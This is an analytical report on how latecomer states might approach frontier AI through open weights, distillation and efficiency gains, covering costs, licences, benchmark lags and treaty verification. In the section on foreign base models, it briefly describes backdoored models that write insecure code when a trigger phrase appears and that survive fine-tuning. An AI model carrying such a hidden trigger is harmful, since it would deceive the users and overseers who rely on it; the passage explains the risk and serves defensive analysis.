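# Open weights, distillation and algorithmic efficiency as routes for latecomer states to near-frontier AI

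## What counts as reaching near-frontier AI, and why do a state's odds matter?

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models at a given date. They are general-purpose, so one model can write software, summarise a contract and work through a graduate-level physics problem. Only a few companies build them. Every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States, as measured by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities.

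A latecomer state is one whose developers are not at the AI frontier but that is trying to reach or approach it. A near-frontier model is within about six months of the public frontier on broad measures of capability. The public frontier excludes models that companies have built but not released. A latecomer can get closer to the frontier by using models that others release, by training its own models on the outputs of stronger ones, or by waiting while the computing power needed for a given capability falls. How close these routes can bring a state to the frontier matters to anyone who wants states to give up developing frontier AI, because the value of what a state gives up depends on how likely it was to succeed.

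### How companies make and serve a frontier model

A model of this kind is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that takes in and produces text, images or sound. Its weights (also called parameters) encode what it has learned. They are numbers that set the strength of the connections between the network's units. *Kimi K3*, the documentation for a model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, lists a total of 2.8 trillion weights, of which about 104 billion are active at a time. The weights are saved as a file, and anyone who has that file and enough suitable chips can run the model.

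Developers set the weights by training the model in stages, the first of which is pretraining. A training program feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. The program then adjusts the weights slightly so that the one that did come next would have got a higher probability, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. The pretraining loss is the average of −log *p* over all the words and fragments predicted, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct one, and lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes loss as a measure of how well a raw model can compress the information in text (text that a model predicts well takes less space to store). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts,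 pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Pretraining produces a "base model", which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. To make it useful, developers post-train it on chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training program adjusts the weights towards attempts that score well. The scores can come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. Kaplan explains that models learn to solve science problems and write code through reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss does not measure these gains, so two models with the same loss can differ a good deal in what they can do.

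Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per active parameter per piece of text, so a model with 100 billion active parameters and ten trillion pieces of text needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It also finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from larger models alone. According to the report, post-training needs only a moderate amount of computing but a lot of labour. This gives some help to a state with few chips and good engineers, although models that reason at length need more computing both to train and to run.

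Each request to a finished model runs through its weights on chips in a data centre, which is called inference. People can use a closed model only through its developer's or a partner's service, and the provider keeps the weights and can cut customers off. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights and run them elsewhere, and the developer cannot take them back, though the training data and methods may stay secret.

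### Three routes

The shortest route is to use somebody else's open-weight model. A ministry, university or company downloads the weights and runs them on its own or rented chips, without paying for the training. It gets a finished model, but not necessarily the knowledge to make the next one.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. A developer asks the teacher many questions, collects the answers (often with the reasoning written out) and trains the student to produce similar ones. The teacher can be a closed model because the developer doesn't need its weights.

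The slowest route is to wait for algorithmic efficiency to improve. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability developers get per unit of training compute, and it rises as researchers find better methods, prepare better data and improve post-training. Reaching a fixed capability therefore takes less compute over time. A state may be able to use the same chips to train a model that was out of its reach a few years earlier, although the frontier will have moved by then.

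A developer could combine these routes by downloading an open-weight model, training it further on the outputs of a stronger closed model, and using methods that did not exist a year earlier.

### Four levels of success

Whether a state can "get to" advanced AI depends on what the state is supposed to be able to do, and there are at least four possibilities.

A state might be able to run a strong model that somebody else has released, which takes chips, electricity and some engineers. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reported that developers could download, modify, fine-tune and run it locally. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the same kind of release for its successor in November. Epoch AI calculates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best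 closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, so a state can use a near-frontier model without being able to build one.

Adapting a released model is harder. A state might train it further on its own language, laws or medical records, or on tasks that matter to its armed forces. This requires data, people who know post-training and a moderate amount of computing power. The adapted model can be better than the original at the chosen tasks, but the state still depends on a foreign developer for the base model and its successors.

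Training a near-frontier model at home includes doing the pretraining. A state that can do this can train another model when the frontier moves, even if others stop publishing weights. A national champion that heavily post-trains foreign weights and announces a model with near-frontier scores has adapted a model, but has not shown that it could train one from scratch.

Leading means having the most capable model in existence, and two of the routes cannot achieve that, almost by definition. Adopting a released model gives a state only that model's capabilities. Distillation needs a teacher that already exists, so it cannot directly push the best capabilities any further (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) similarly argues that copying the leaders' ideas and training on their outputs mainly help companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing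 power to catch up. Such companies could overtake the leaders only by finding new methods and improving data faster than the leaders do.

China's odds of reaching near-frontier AI and of taking the lead differ so much that a single figure for "China's chances in AI" would be of little use. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones since 2023 by an average of seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, so Chinese developers have been within the six-month near-frontier line at their best and slightly outside it on average. A Chinese company should therefore have a decent chance of training a model within six months of the frontier during the next year. The chance that a Chinese model will take the lead is lower, since none has done so in this period, but it isn't zero, because a few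 years is a short record and one breakthrough could break the pattern.

### Why anyone estimates the odds

A success estimate is the probability that a state will reach a stated level of AI capability by a stated date. A finance ministry might want one before it pays for a national model. A more contentious use is in proposals for international agreements to limit frontier AI.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty between China and the NATO members that would cap the computing power used to train any one model. Such a treaty would reduce risks that all states share, but broad restrictions would also mean losing some of AI's benefits. Finke suggests that one could model each signatory as a rational actor with beliefs about the risks, the benefits and its own chance of reaching a given capability before the others. Finke adds that signatories'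 incentives "may depend sensitively" on the gap between the leading state and the next.

A latecomer state that promises not to develop frontier AI gives up the option of trying. Let *p* be its chance of success, *V* the value of success beyond what the state would have anyway, and *C* the cost of the attempt. If the state cares only about expected value, the option is worth about *pV* − *C*, or nothing when that figure is negative, since the state could choose not to try. Other states would have to provide that much in money, technology or security for the promise to leave it no worse off. They would need to provide very little when *p* is close to zero.

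Risk aversion lowers the figure further. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a hypothetical in which the United States and China agree in advance to share the gains from superintelligence, because each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. If so, a state with a 20% chance of getting everything would accept a guaranteed share somewhat below 20%.

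It matters whether *p* and *V* describe leading or getting near the frontier. If nearly all the value goes to whoever is first, a good chance of coming second is worth little, and the low odds of leading are what count. If most of the value comes from using capable models across an economy, the odds of getting near the frontier matter more. Open-weight releases complicate this because they also improve what the state would have without any effort of its own. That makes *V* smaller, since being able to train good models can be worth less when running them is easy.

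Several proposals offer states benefits in return for cooperation. One idea in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) is to distribute AI resources and technologies to states that are not at the forefront, so that they have a reason to join. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) discusses commitments by leading states to share financial windfalls and useful technologies so that other states do not pursue risky development of their own. It argues that a recipient may gain more this way than from an uncertain winner-takes-all race. That may well be true for a state with a 1% chance of winning, but it is much less obvious for one with a 30% chance.

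A state's odds also affect its bargaining power. In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager use game theory to model a bargain in which a lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. Intuitively, a laggard just behind the leader would rather keep racing, while a leader far ahead has little reason to offer anything. A state that nobody expects to catch up therefore loses less by signing, but it also has less to threaten with. Compensating a laggard with technology can also change its odds. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing some technologies could narrow the gap and draw a laggard into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

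Compensation may not be a state's only reason to sign. It might also sign for its own safety, because the agreement restrains everyone else too. Finke assumes that signatories take AI as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s, and a government that did might accept very modest compensation. But it would still want to know what it was giving up, and so would its domestic opponents.

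### What a count of chips can miss

Low estimates of latecomers' chances are common. The research organisation Forethought advises middle powers against developing their own frontier AI because it "seems very hard for them to catch up with the US". Robinson, Segerie and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, but about a partnership of such states rather than any one of them alone.

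The natural way to estimate a state's odds is to count the chips, money and researchers that go into a frontier model. Chips are especially convenient to count because their supply chain is narrow and can be monitored. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to hunting for secret data centres. Some proposals would also use chips for enforcement. Under the non-proliferation regime in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), keeping access to advanced chips would give states a reason to join, and companies that lost that access could not compete at the frontier.

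Each of the three routes may raise *p*, for at least some of the four levels, without changing these counts. Downloaded weights come from training that somebody else paid for, so they add nothing to the national AI budget. Distillation uses ordinary access to a foreign service to produce training data. Better algorithms let each existing chip do more.

People who design agreements know about part of the problem. Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification, and Finke accepts that better data and algorithms would keep improving AI under a cap on compute. Yet Finke calculates how much notice a state should give before leaving the treaty from a scenario he treats as representative, in which an outsider acquires enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit. His figure of four months comes from the fastest construction of a frontier data centre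 so far. An outsider that caught up through copied outputs and better methods might not need to build anything that the signatories would notice.

The worry became more concrete in December 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took no more than 10^26 operations to train. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because unmonitored computing clusters might soon be large enough to be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply that the strongest models may have used more, since the disclosure covered only "most" of them. It is therefore better evidence of the compute needed to get near the frontier than of the compute needed to lead.

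A falling compute requirement does not by itself bring a latecomer nearer to the frontier, because the leaders can use better algorithms too and have more chips to use them on. A state's chance of reaching today's capabilities can therefore rise steadily while its chance of catching the leaders stays the same.

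## What does a state gain when a strong model's weights are released?

Released weights give a state a finished model that it can run, alter and learn from without needing anything more from the developer. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a useful example because it is very large and close to the frontier.

### Running the model on domestic machines

A company that sells access to a closed model can raise its prices, change the model, or drop a customer because the company's government tells it to. A ministry that runs downloaded weights on its own machines avoids these risks, and its confidential files never have to leave the country. The state must control the hardware to get these benefits, because a ministry that rents chips abroad still depends on a foreign supplier. Chinese companies ran into this problem in November 2026, when a new US rule imposed licensing requirements to restrict their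 access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Running K3.1 Pro takes a great deal of memory. The model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, in which most of the weights sit in 896 groups called experts. For each token (a word or word fragment), the model uses 16 of these experts and two more that are always active, so it uses only about 104 billion weights at a time. But it may use different experts for the next token, so all 2.8 trillion weights have to stay in memory.

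Moonshot AI trained K3 to work with weights of 4 bits, or half a byte, each. At that size, 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1.4 terabytes. The actual size is 1.56 terabytes, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), because parts of the model use more precise numbers. K3.1 Pro's file is equally large. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes at least six chips (1,560 ÷ 288 ≈ 5.4). A standard server has eight, with 2,304 gigabytes in total, which leaves about 740 gigabytes for the working memory that the model needs for every conversation. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a popular program for serving models, recommends eight B300s as the easiest arrangement but warns that K3 "can barely fit". With Nvidia's previous generation of chips, it takes 16.

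K3 runs slowly on older chips. In a test cited by Spheron, it produced 14 tokens a second in total across four conversations on 32 of Nvidia's H100s. That speed might be enough for trying out the model or processing documents overnight, but not for a busy ministry. A state that cannot buy American chips may be able to use Chinese ones, since TechNode reports that Huawei has announced support for K3.1 Pro on its Atlas A3 and Ascend 950 systems.

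### From one server to a whole country

A B300 cost $7.19 an hour to rent in late November 2026, down from $7.72 at the end of October, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). At the November price, renting a server with eight of them for a year would cost 8 × 7.19 × 8,760, or about $504,000. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300*, which reports tests from August, uses prices of $2.26 to $3.00. At those rates the same server would cost between $158,000 and $210,000 a year.

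Spheron, which rents out chips, ran K3.1 Pro on one of these servers and measured 2,073 output tokens a second while it handled 64 requests at once, or about 32 tokens a second for each request. A server running at this rate all year would produce 65 billion tokens, at a cost of $7.71 per million.

Now suppose 10 million people use the model every day and each gets 10,000 tokens, including the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. That averages 1.16 million tokens a second, which would keep 558 servers fully busy. Demand varies over the day, and if the peak is twice the average, the state needs about 1,120 servers with 8,900 chips in total, which rent for roughly $560 million a year, or $56 per user. Each server covers about 9,000 people.

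AI agents that work without a break would use far more computing power. Each takes up one sixty-fourth of a server, at about $7,900 a year, so 100,000 agents would need 12,500 chips and cost almost $790 million a year.

These costs are rough estimates, and good engineering could lower them a lot. SemiAnalysis got 6,083 tokens a second from each chip when K3 served coding agents at 50 tokens a second per user. That figure counts both input and output tokens, so it isn't directly comparable with Spheron's. But Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips to run K3, which would cost about $4 million a year but leave room for long documents, more users and hardware failures.

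Running the model at home may not save money. Simon Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) lists the price of Moonshot's own service as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At that price, output for the 10 million users would cost $365 million. Adding input would bring the total to $560 million only if users sent about 2.7 tokens for every token they received. With lighter use, a state would pay more to run the model itself than to buy the service, in exchange for control.

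### Fine-tuning and local languages

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples. A justice ministry might collect several thousand legal questions, have its lawyers write good answers, and train the model to produce similar ones.

Fine-tuning every weight takes a lot of memory. A common method keeps about 16 bytes per weight, which covers the weight itself, the direction in which to adjust it and some running averages that smooth the adjustments. For 2.8 trillion weights that makes 45 terabytes, which takes at least 156 B300s to hold. Engineers often use a shortcut called low-rank adaptation, which a state can run on a few servers. They leave a matrix of weights *W* as it is, add the product of two much thinner matrices, *BA*, and train only *B* and *A*. If *W* has 7,168 rows and columns, matching the width of K3's layers, it has 51 million entries.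 If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, they have 229,000 entries between them, less than half a percent as many.

Low-rank adaptation is good for changing a model's style or its behaviour on a narrow task, but it is probably not enough to teach the model a language it barely knows. For that, a state can continue the pretraining on a large body of local text. By the rule of six operations per active weight per token, 100 billion tokens would take about 6 × 10^22 operations. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, this is 17,000 chip-hours, or $125,000 at the November rental price. Training such a large model is likely to be less efficient in practice, but a small state could afford even ten times that cost. For many languages, finding 100 billion tokens of decent text would be harder than paying for the training.

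The state would also be hampered by not having the original training data. A model that trains only on new text tends to lose some of its old skills. Engineers can limit the damage by mixing in text similar to the original pretraining data, but they have to guess what that data was. The state is also limited by the vocabulary it inherits. K3 has about 160,000 tokens, and a language with few tokens of its own needs more of them per sentence, which makes answers in that language slower and more expensive.

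### Using the model as a teacher

An open-weight model can also generate training data for a different model. Thinking Machines, an American company, used several to generate training data for Inkling, which it released with open weights in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that one of them was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an earlier model in the same family as K3.

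According to Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, Thinking Machines first pretrained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. It then fine-tuned the model on synthetic data from K2.5 and other open-weight teachers. Most of the post-training compute went into the reinforcement learning that followed, for which the company collected more than 30 million attempts at tasks.

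Kimi K2.5 therefore helped with one early step of post-training. Thinking Machines still had to do the pretraining and reinforcement learning, and find the chips and engineers for both. Inkling was not a frontier model either. Willison quotes the company as saying that it is not the strongest model available and is meant to be a good base for customisation. A state without a laboratory like Thinking Machines shouldn't expect to produce a similar model by using Kimi K2.5 as a teacher.

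The case does show that using one model to train another can be legal. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay from a venture capital firm that wants American laboratories to sell training rights, points out that Thinking Machines could lawfully train on outputs from Kimi but not make equivalent use of outputs from GPT or Claude. Also, when a state runs the teacher model on its own machines, no provider can see or block its millions of queries.

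### What the weights do not contain

A model's weights reveal little about how the developer trained it. The main exception is the architecture, which anyone running the model needs to know. Moonshot credits K3's architecture and other changes with a roughly 2.5-fold improvement in scaling efficiency over Kimi K2, and other developers can copy the architecture. Open releases often come with technical reports and useful code too. vLLM's team reports that Moonshot published a fast program for K3's attention layers, which an outside engineer then improved for H100 chips. The team tested the improvements within a day and added them to its own software.

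Developers who release a model's weights usually don't release its training data. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-NVFP4* describes Inkling's data as coming from public sources, third parties and synthetic generation, with some filtering and removal of duplicates, which is too little detail for anyone to rebuild the data set. The weights also don't record the proportions of each kind of data, the settings of each training stage or the experiments that failed. A team that knows which experiments failed can avoid using scarce computing power to repeat them.

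From 27 July 2026, anyone who downloaded K3 had the same weights that Moonshot started from when it made K3.1 Pro. By late October, Moonshot had produced this better model through further post-training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the gains to much more post-training compute and to joint reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. For this, the company improved its training software, the simulated environments in which the model practises, the scheduling of the model's attempts and the checks on task quality. The score on Moonshot's internal test of long coding tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. To match that improvement, a state with K3 on its servers would have needed its own post-training compute, software, environments and task checks.

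Building a successor with new pretraining is a bigger step. Training a model with as many active weights as K3 on 45 trillion tokens, the number Thinking Machines used for Inkling, would take about 2.8 × 10^25 operations. On the same assumption about chip speed, that is 10,000 chips for a month, which would cost about $56 million to rent. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that training a near-frontier model costs relatively little compared with deploying one on a large scale. The figures here are consistent with that, since the national service above would cost ten times as much every year. But the $56 million covers only the final run, not the trial runs, data or staff.

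Besides money, pretraining requires tightly networked hardware and experienced engineers. The servers of a national service can work independently, so a state can add them a few at a time and tolerate some failures. In a pretraining run, thousands of chips have to work in step over a very fast network for weeks. The engineers need to know what to do when hardware fails or the loss suddenly jumps, and people mostly learn this by working on earlier runs. A country could have hundreds of people who are good at fine-tuning and serving models but nobody who has run a large pretraining job.

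Even a developer with this experience depends on its hardware. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and expects to take at least twice as long if it can no longer use chips abroad. A state with Moonshot's weights but no training cluster would be in a much worse position to develop new models.

However, a state may be able to put off new pretraining for some time. In November 2026 the Chinese company Z.AI built GLM-5.4 on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, and it says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. If developers can keep improving old models this way, a state that is good at adaptation could get more years of use from the weights it already has. It would still need engineers who can come up with such improvements.

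### Licence terms

What a state may do with a downloaded model depends on the licence. Moonshot AI's licence for K3 lets anyone use, modify, fine-tune and sell the model without paying a fee. The licence has no clause against training other models on K3's outputs.

The restrictions apply to large businesses. A company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently.

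Neither condition applies to internal use, so a ministry can run K3 for its own staff without further permission. A free public chatbot isn't internal use, but it also seems exempt because both conditions concern commercial use. A state-owned telecoms company that wanted to sell K3 to local start-ups would probably need Moonshot's agreement, because the $20 million threshold covers all of a company's revenue and most national telecoms companies earn far more than that.

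Licence terms can also change between releases. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists a separate licence for the newer model, so a government can't assume K3's terms carry over. Thinking Machines released Inkling under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence without such revenue thresholds.

### Depending on a foreign base model

Many developers already build on the same few foreign models. Sequoia cites figures showing that Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, accounted for 1% of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. A flaw in a popular base model may therefore appear in many products.

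Political bias is one concern. Chinese regulations require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a Chinese model may refuse to discuss Tiananmen or Taiwan, or repeat the government's position. Refusals are fairly easy to notice and train away. In 2025 the American company Perplexity did this with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and released the result as R1 1776. A slant from the choice of pretraining data is harder to deal with, because it can affect which facts the model mentions on subjects nobody thought to test. American models have their own slants, which might bother the Indonesian or Saudi government as much as Chinese ones would.

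A model could also contain a backdoor, harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. It might write secure code except when a certain phrase occurs in the request. With a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens there are about 10^26 possible five-token phrases, so testers can't try them all. Sequoia Capital says that having the weights is not enough to prove that a model has no backdoor, and that implanted behaviour has survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training in research. It does not allege that any Chinese model has a backdoor. A state might reasonably accept this risk for a tourist information service but not for an air-defence system.

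Finally, the state can keep the version it has for as long as it likes, but it has no say over whether the developer fixes faults, adds recent knowledge or improves the model's performance in a small language. Sequoia argues that if Chinese developers stopped publishing their strongest models, the products others have built on them would keep working but fall behind.

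## How far behind the best closed models are open-weight models?

A state that downloads an open model gets capabilities that some closed model had weeks or months earlier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag as the number of days between an open model's release and the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high. The scores come from the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, launched in October to track capability over time on one scale.

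### One model, several lags

Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on the Progress Index, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached on 1 September 2026. Moonshot opened K3.1 Pro to users of its own service on 23 October, 52 days later, and published the weights on 4 November, so the lag was 64 days when the weights came out. A lag measured up to the present grows by a day every day until somebody publishes the weights of a stronger model, so by 3 December it had reached 93 days.

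These figures are easy to confuse. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Moonshot had caught up with the American model "within 93 days", when it had taken 52 or 64.

The gap can also be measured in points. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the Progress Index, 31 points more than K3.1 Pro. Converting that gap into days requires knowing how fast the closed models have been improving.

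Raschka also gives release-day lags for some earlier open models:

| Open-weight model | Weights published | First closed model at that level | Lag on release day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 23 July 2024 | GPT-4o | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | o1-preview | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |
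| Ergo (Amazon) | 1 December 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days |

Raschka names the closed model only for K3.1 Pro and Ergo. In the other three rows, subtracting the lag from the open model's release date gives the date OpenAI released the closed model shown. On 3 December, Ergo was the best American open model and had a lag of 177 days, 84 days longer than its Chinese rival's.

Release-day figures somewhat understate how far behind open models are in use, because a state has to use each model until the next one arrives. If a model has a lag of *L* days on release and its successor comes out *T* days later, the average lag in between is *L* + *T*/2. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 100 days after K3's. If a ministry had used K3 throughout that time, its lag would have grown from 95 days to 195, with an average of 145. It could have reduced its lag by switching to another laboratory's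 model, if a better one was available.

### Epoch AI's averages

Epoch AI estimates that open models trailed closed ones on its *Epoch Capabilities Index* by an average of 3.5 months between January 2023 and October 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Its average for 1 January to 28 May 2026 is four months.

The increase may not mean much, because Epoch calculated the two averages differently. For the earlier one, it took each score that both groups had reached and measured how much later open models reached it. This leaves out scores that open models had not reached yet. For the later one, it took the best open model available on each day and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The daily average therefore includes the growth in the lag as an open model ages, before a better one is released. The later period also ended two months before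 Moonshot published Kimi K3.

The rule for deciding when an open model has caught up makes a bigger difference to the estimated lag. Epoch recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the test scores. Its 2026 analysis counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations, which is generous to the open model. When Epoch instead requires the open model's central estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rises from four months to six.

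Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, shows why Epoch allows for ties. It scored 151.6, with an interval of 148.4 to 159.3. On the central estimates, it beat OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0) but fell short of Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025, so the strict rule puts K2.6 five months behind at release. The uncertainty is wide enough that the true lag could easily be a couple of months shorter.

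The treatment of ties also explains why Llama 3.1 405B can have a lag of 71 days or none at all. Epoch AI rated it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, so there was no gap until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Raschka gets 71 days by counting from the release in May of GPT-4o, the first closed model to reach Llama's score. Epoch has since changed its statistics again, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents a version with better-founded uncertainty estimates, which should make close comparisons like these less arbitrary.

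Another approach is to fit a trend line to each group's best models and measure the distance between the lines. This also shows whether the gap is growing or shrinking, which is why scaling01 prefers it in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* But a trend line smooths over sudden changes, so it would understate the capability of a model that really did jump above the trend.

### Public tests and private tests

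Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, whose tests it changes from time to time. In October 2026, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was three points below the best closed model on version 4.3. Earlier Moonshot models had also started out three points behind. Kimi K2.6 scored 54 against the leaders' 57 in April (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K2.6*, 2026), and Kimi K3 was three points behind Claude Fable 5 in July (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that K3.1 Pro had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

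A few days later, on 27 October, Artificial Analysis introduced version 5, in which tests with private questions or hidden answers make up 60% of the score. K3.1 Pro scored 46 and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. None of these models had changed, but the gap had grown from three points to 12, and GPT-6 Astra was now 11 points ahead of K3.1 Pro.

On the new version, the gap seems to have stayed about the same during the autumn, so it would be wrong to say that closed models pulled away by nine points. EconoTimes put the gap at 11 to 12 points on 4 December, though its handling of the 93-day figure is a reason for some caution. The lag did grow over these weeks, from 64 to 93 days.

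K3.1 Pro's results vary widely between tests. It scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the highest of any model. On FrontierCode 2.0, a private test that requires code a project's maintainers would accept, no open model scored above 28%, while the leading model scored 46%. On a set of scientific research tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Version 5 covers different skills as well as more private questions, so the private questions can't account for all of the extra nine points.

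The gap also depends on when developers release weights. On 27 October, Moonshot had not yet published K3.1 Pro's weights, and the best downloadable models scored 32, 26 points behind the leader. For a state that needs the weights themselves, Moonshot's release eight days later cut the gap by more than half.

Public tests tend to overstate a model's ability because its developer can prepare for them. Test questions and answers end up in the training data, sometimes by accident. A developer can also train the model on similar tasks, or try several versions and keep the one that scores best. Developers of closed models do these things too, but Epoch AI points to evidence that open models do relatively worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones.

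In a comparison on 17 benchmarks, made before Kimi K3 came out, open models were roughly four to six months behind closed models on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. For each benchmark, the researchers set thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model doing so. This gave about 110 measurements.

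Some of the difference may have other causes. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had access to part of FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, which may have raised closed models' scores. But these problems would have to be large to explain a difference of four months.

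The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also found a gap when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model was about as good as closed models released two months earlier. On the tests that CAISI chose before seeing any results, some of which were not public, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

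CAISI gives each model *i* a capability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)). It then picks the values that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to each of five fields. On CAISI's reported scale, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time.

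The gap varied widely between tests, which the overall score doesn't show. On a public test of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. When both models score near the maximum, a test can't show much difference between them, whether or not anyone has trained on it.

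CAISI found a shorter lag for the next leading open model, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found the model about as capable as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which put it six months behind. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of two Claude models much newer than GPT-5.2. CAISI disagreed, partly because GLM-5.2 scored only 42% on PortBench.

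Private tests don't usually change which models are at the top, but the measured gaps between models can be badly off even when the ranking is sound. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated model quality with and without the benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the answers in training. The order of the models was almost identical, with a correlation of 0.998, but the distances between them changed enough to shift the paper's estimate of how fast AI prices were falling by 0.49 log points a year.

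The best open models have been within the six-month near-frontier limit for most of 2026 on broad public measures, but on private measures they were at or beyond it, at least before Kimi K3. The private figures are probably the better guide for a state that wants to use a model on its own problems, which no developer has trained for.

### Cyber skills and reliability

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. On longer simulated attacks, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025, the institute had measured lags of six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months on cyber tests for GLM-5.3 in October 2026.

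These lags measure the age of the closed models that an open model can match today. They don't predict how long open developers will need to match today's best closed models. For example, in April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber skills that AISI had ever recorded. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before the jump, but AISI warned that this result did not predict whether open models would make the same jump.

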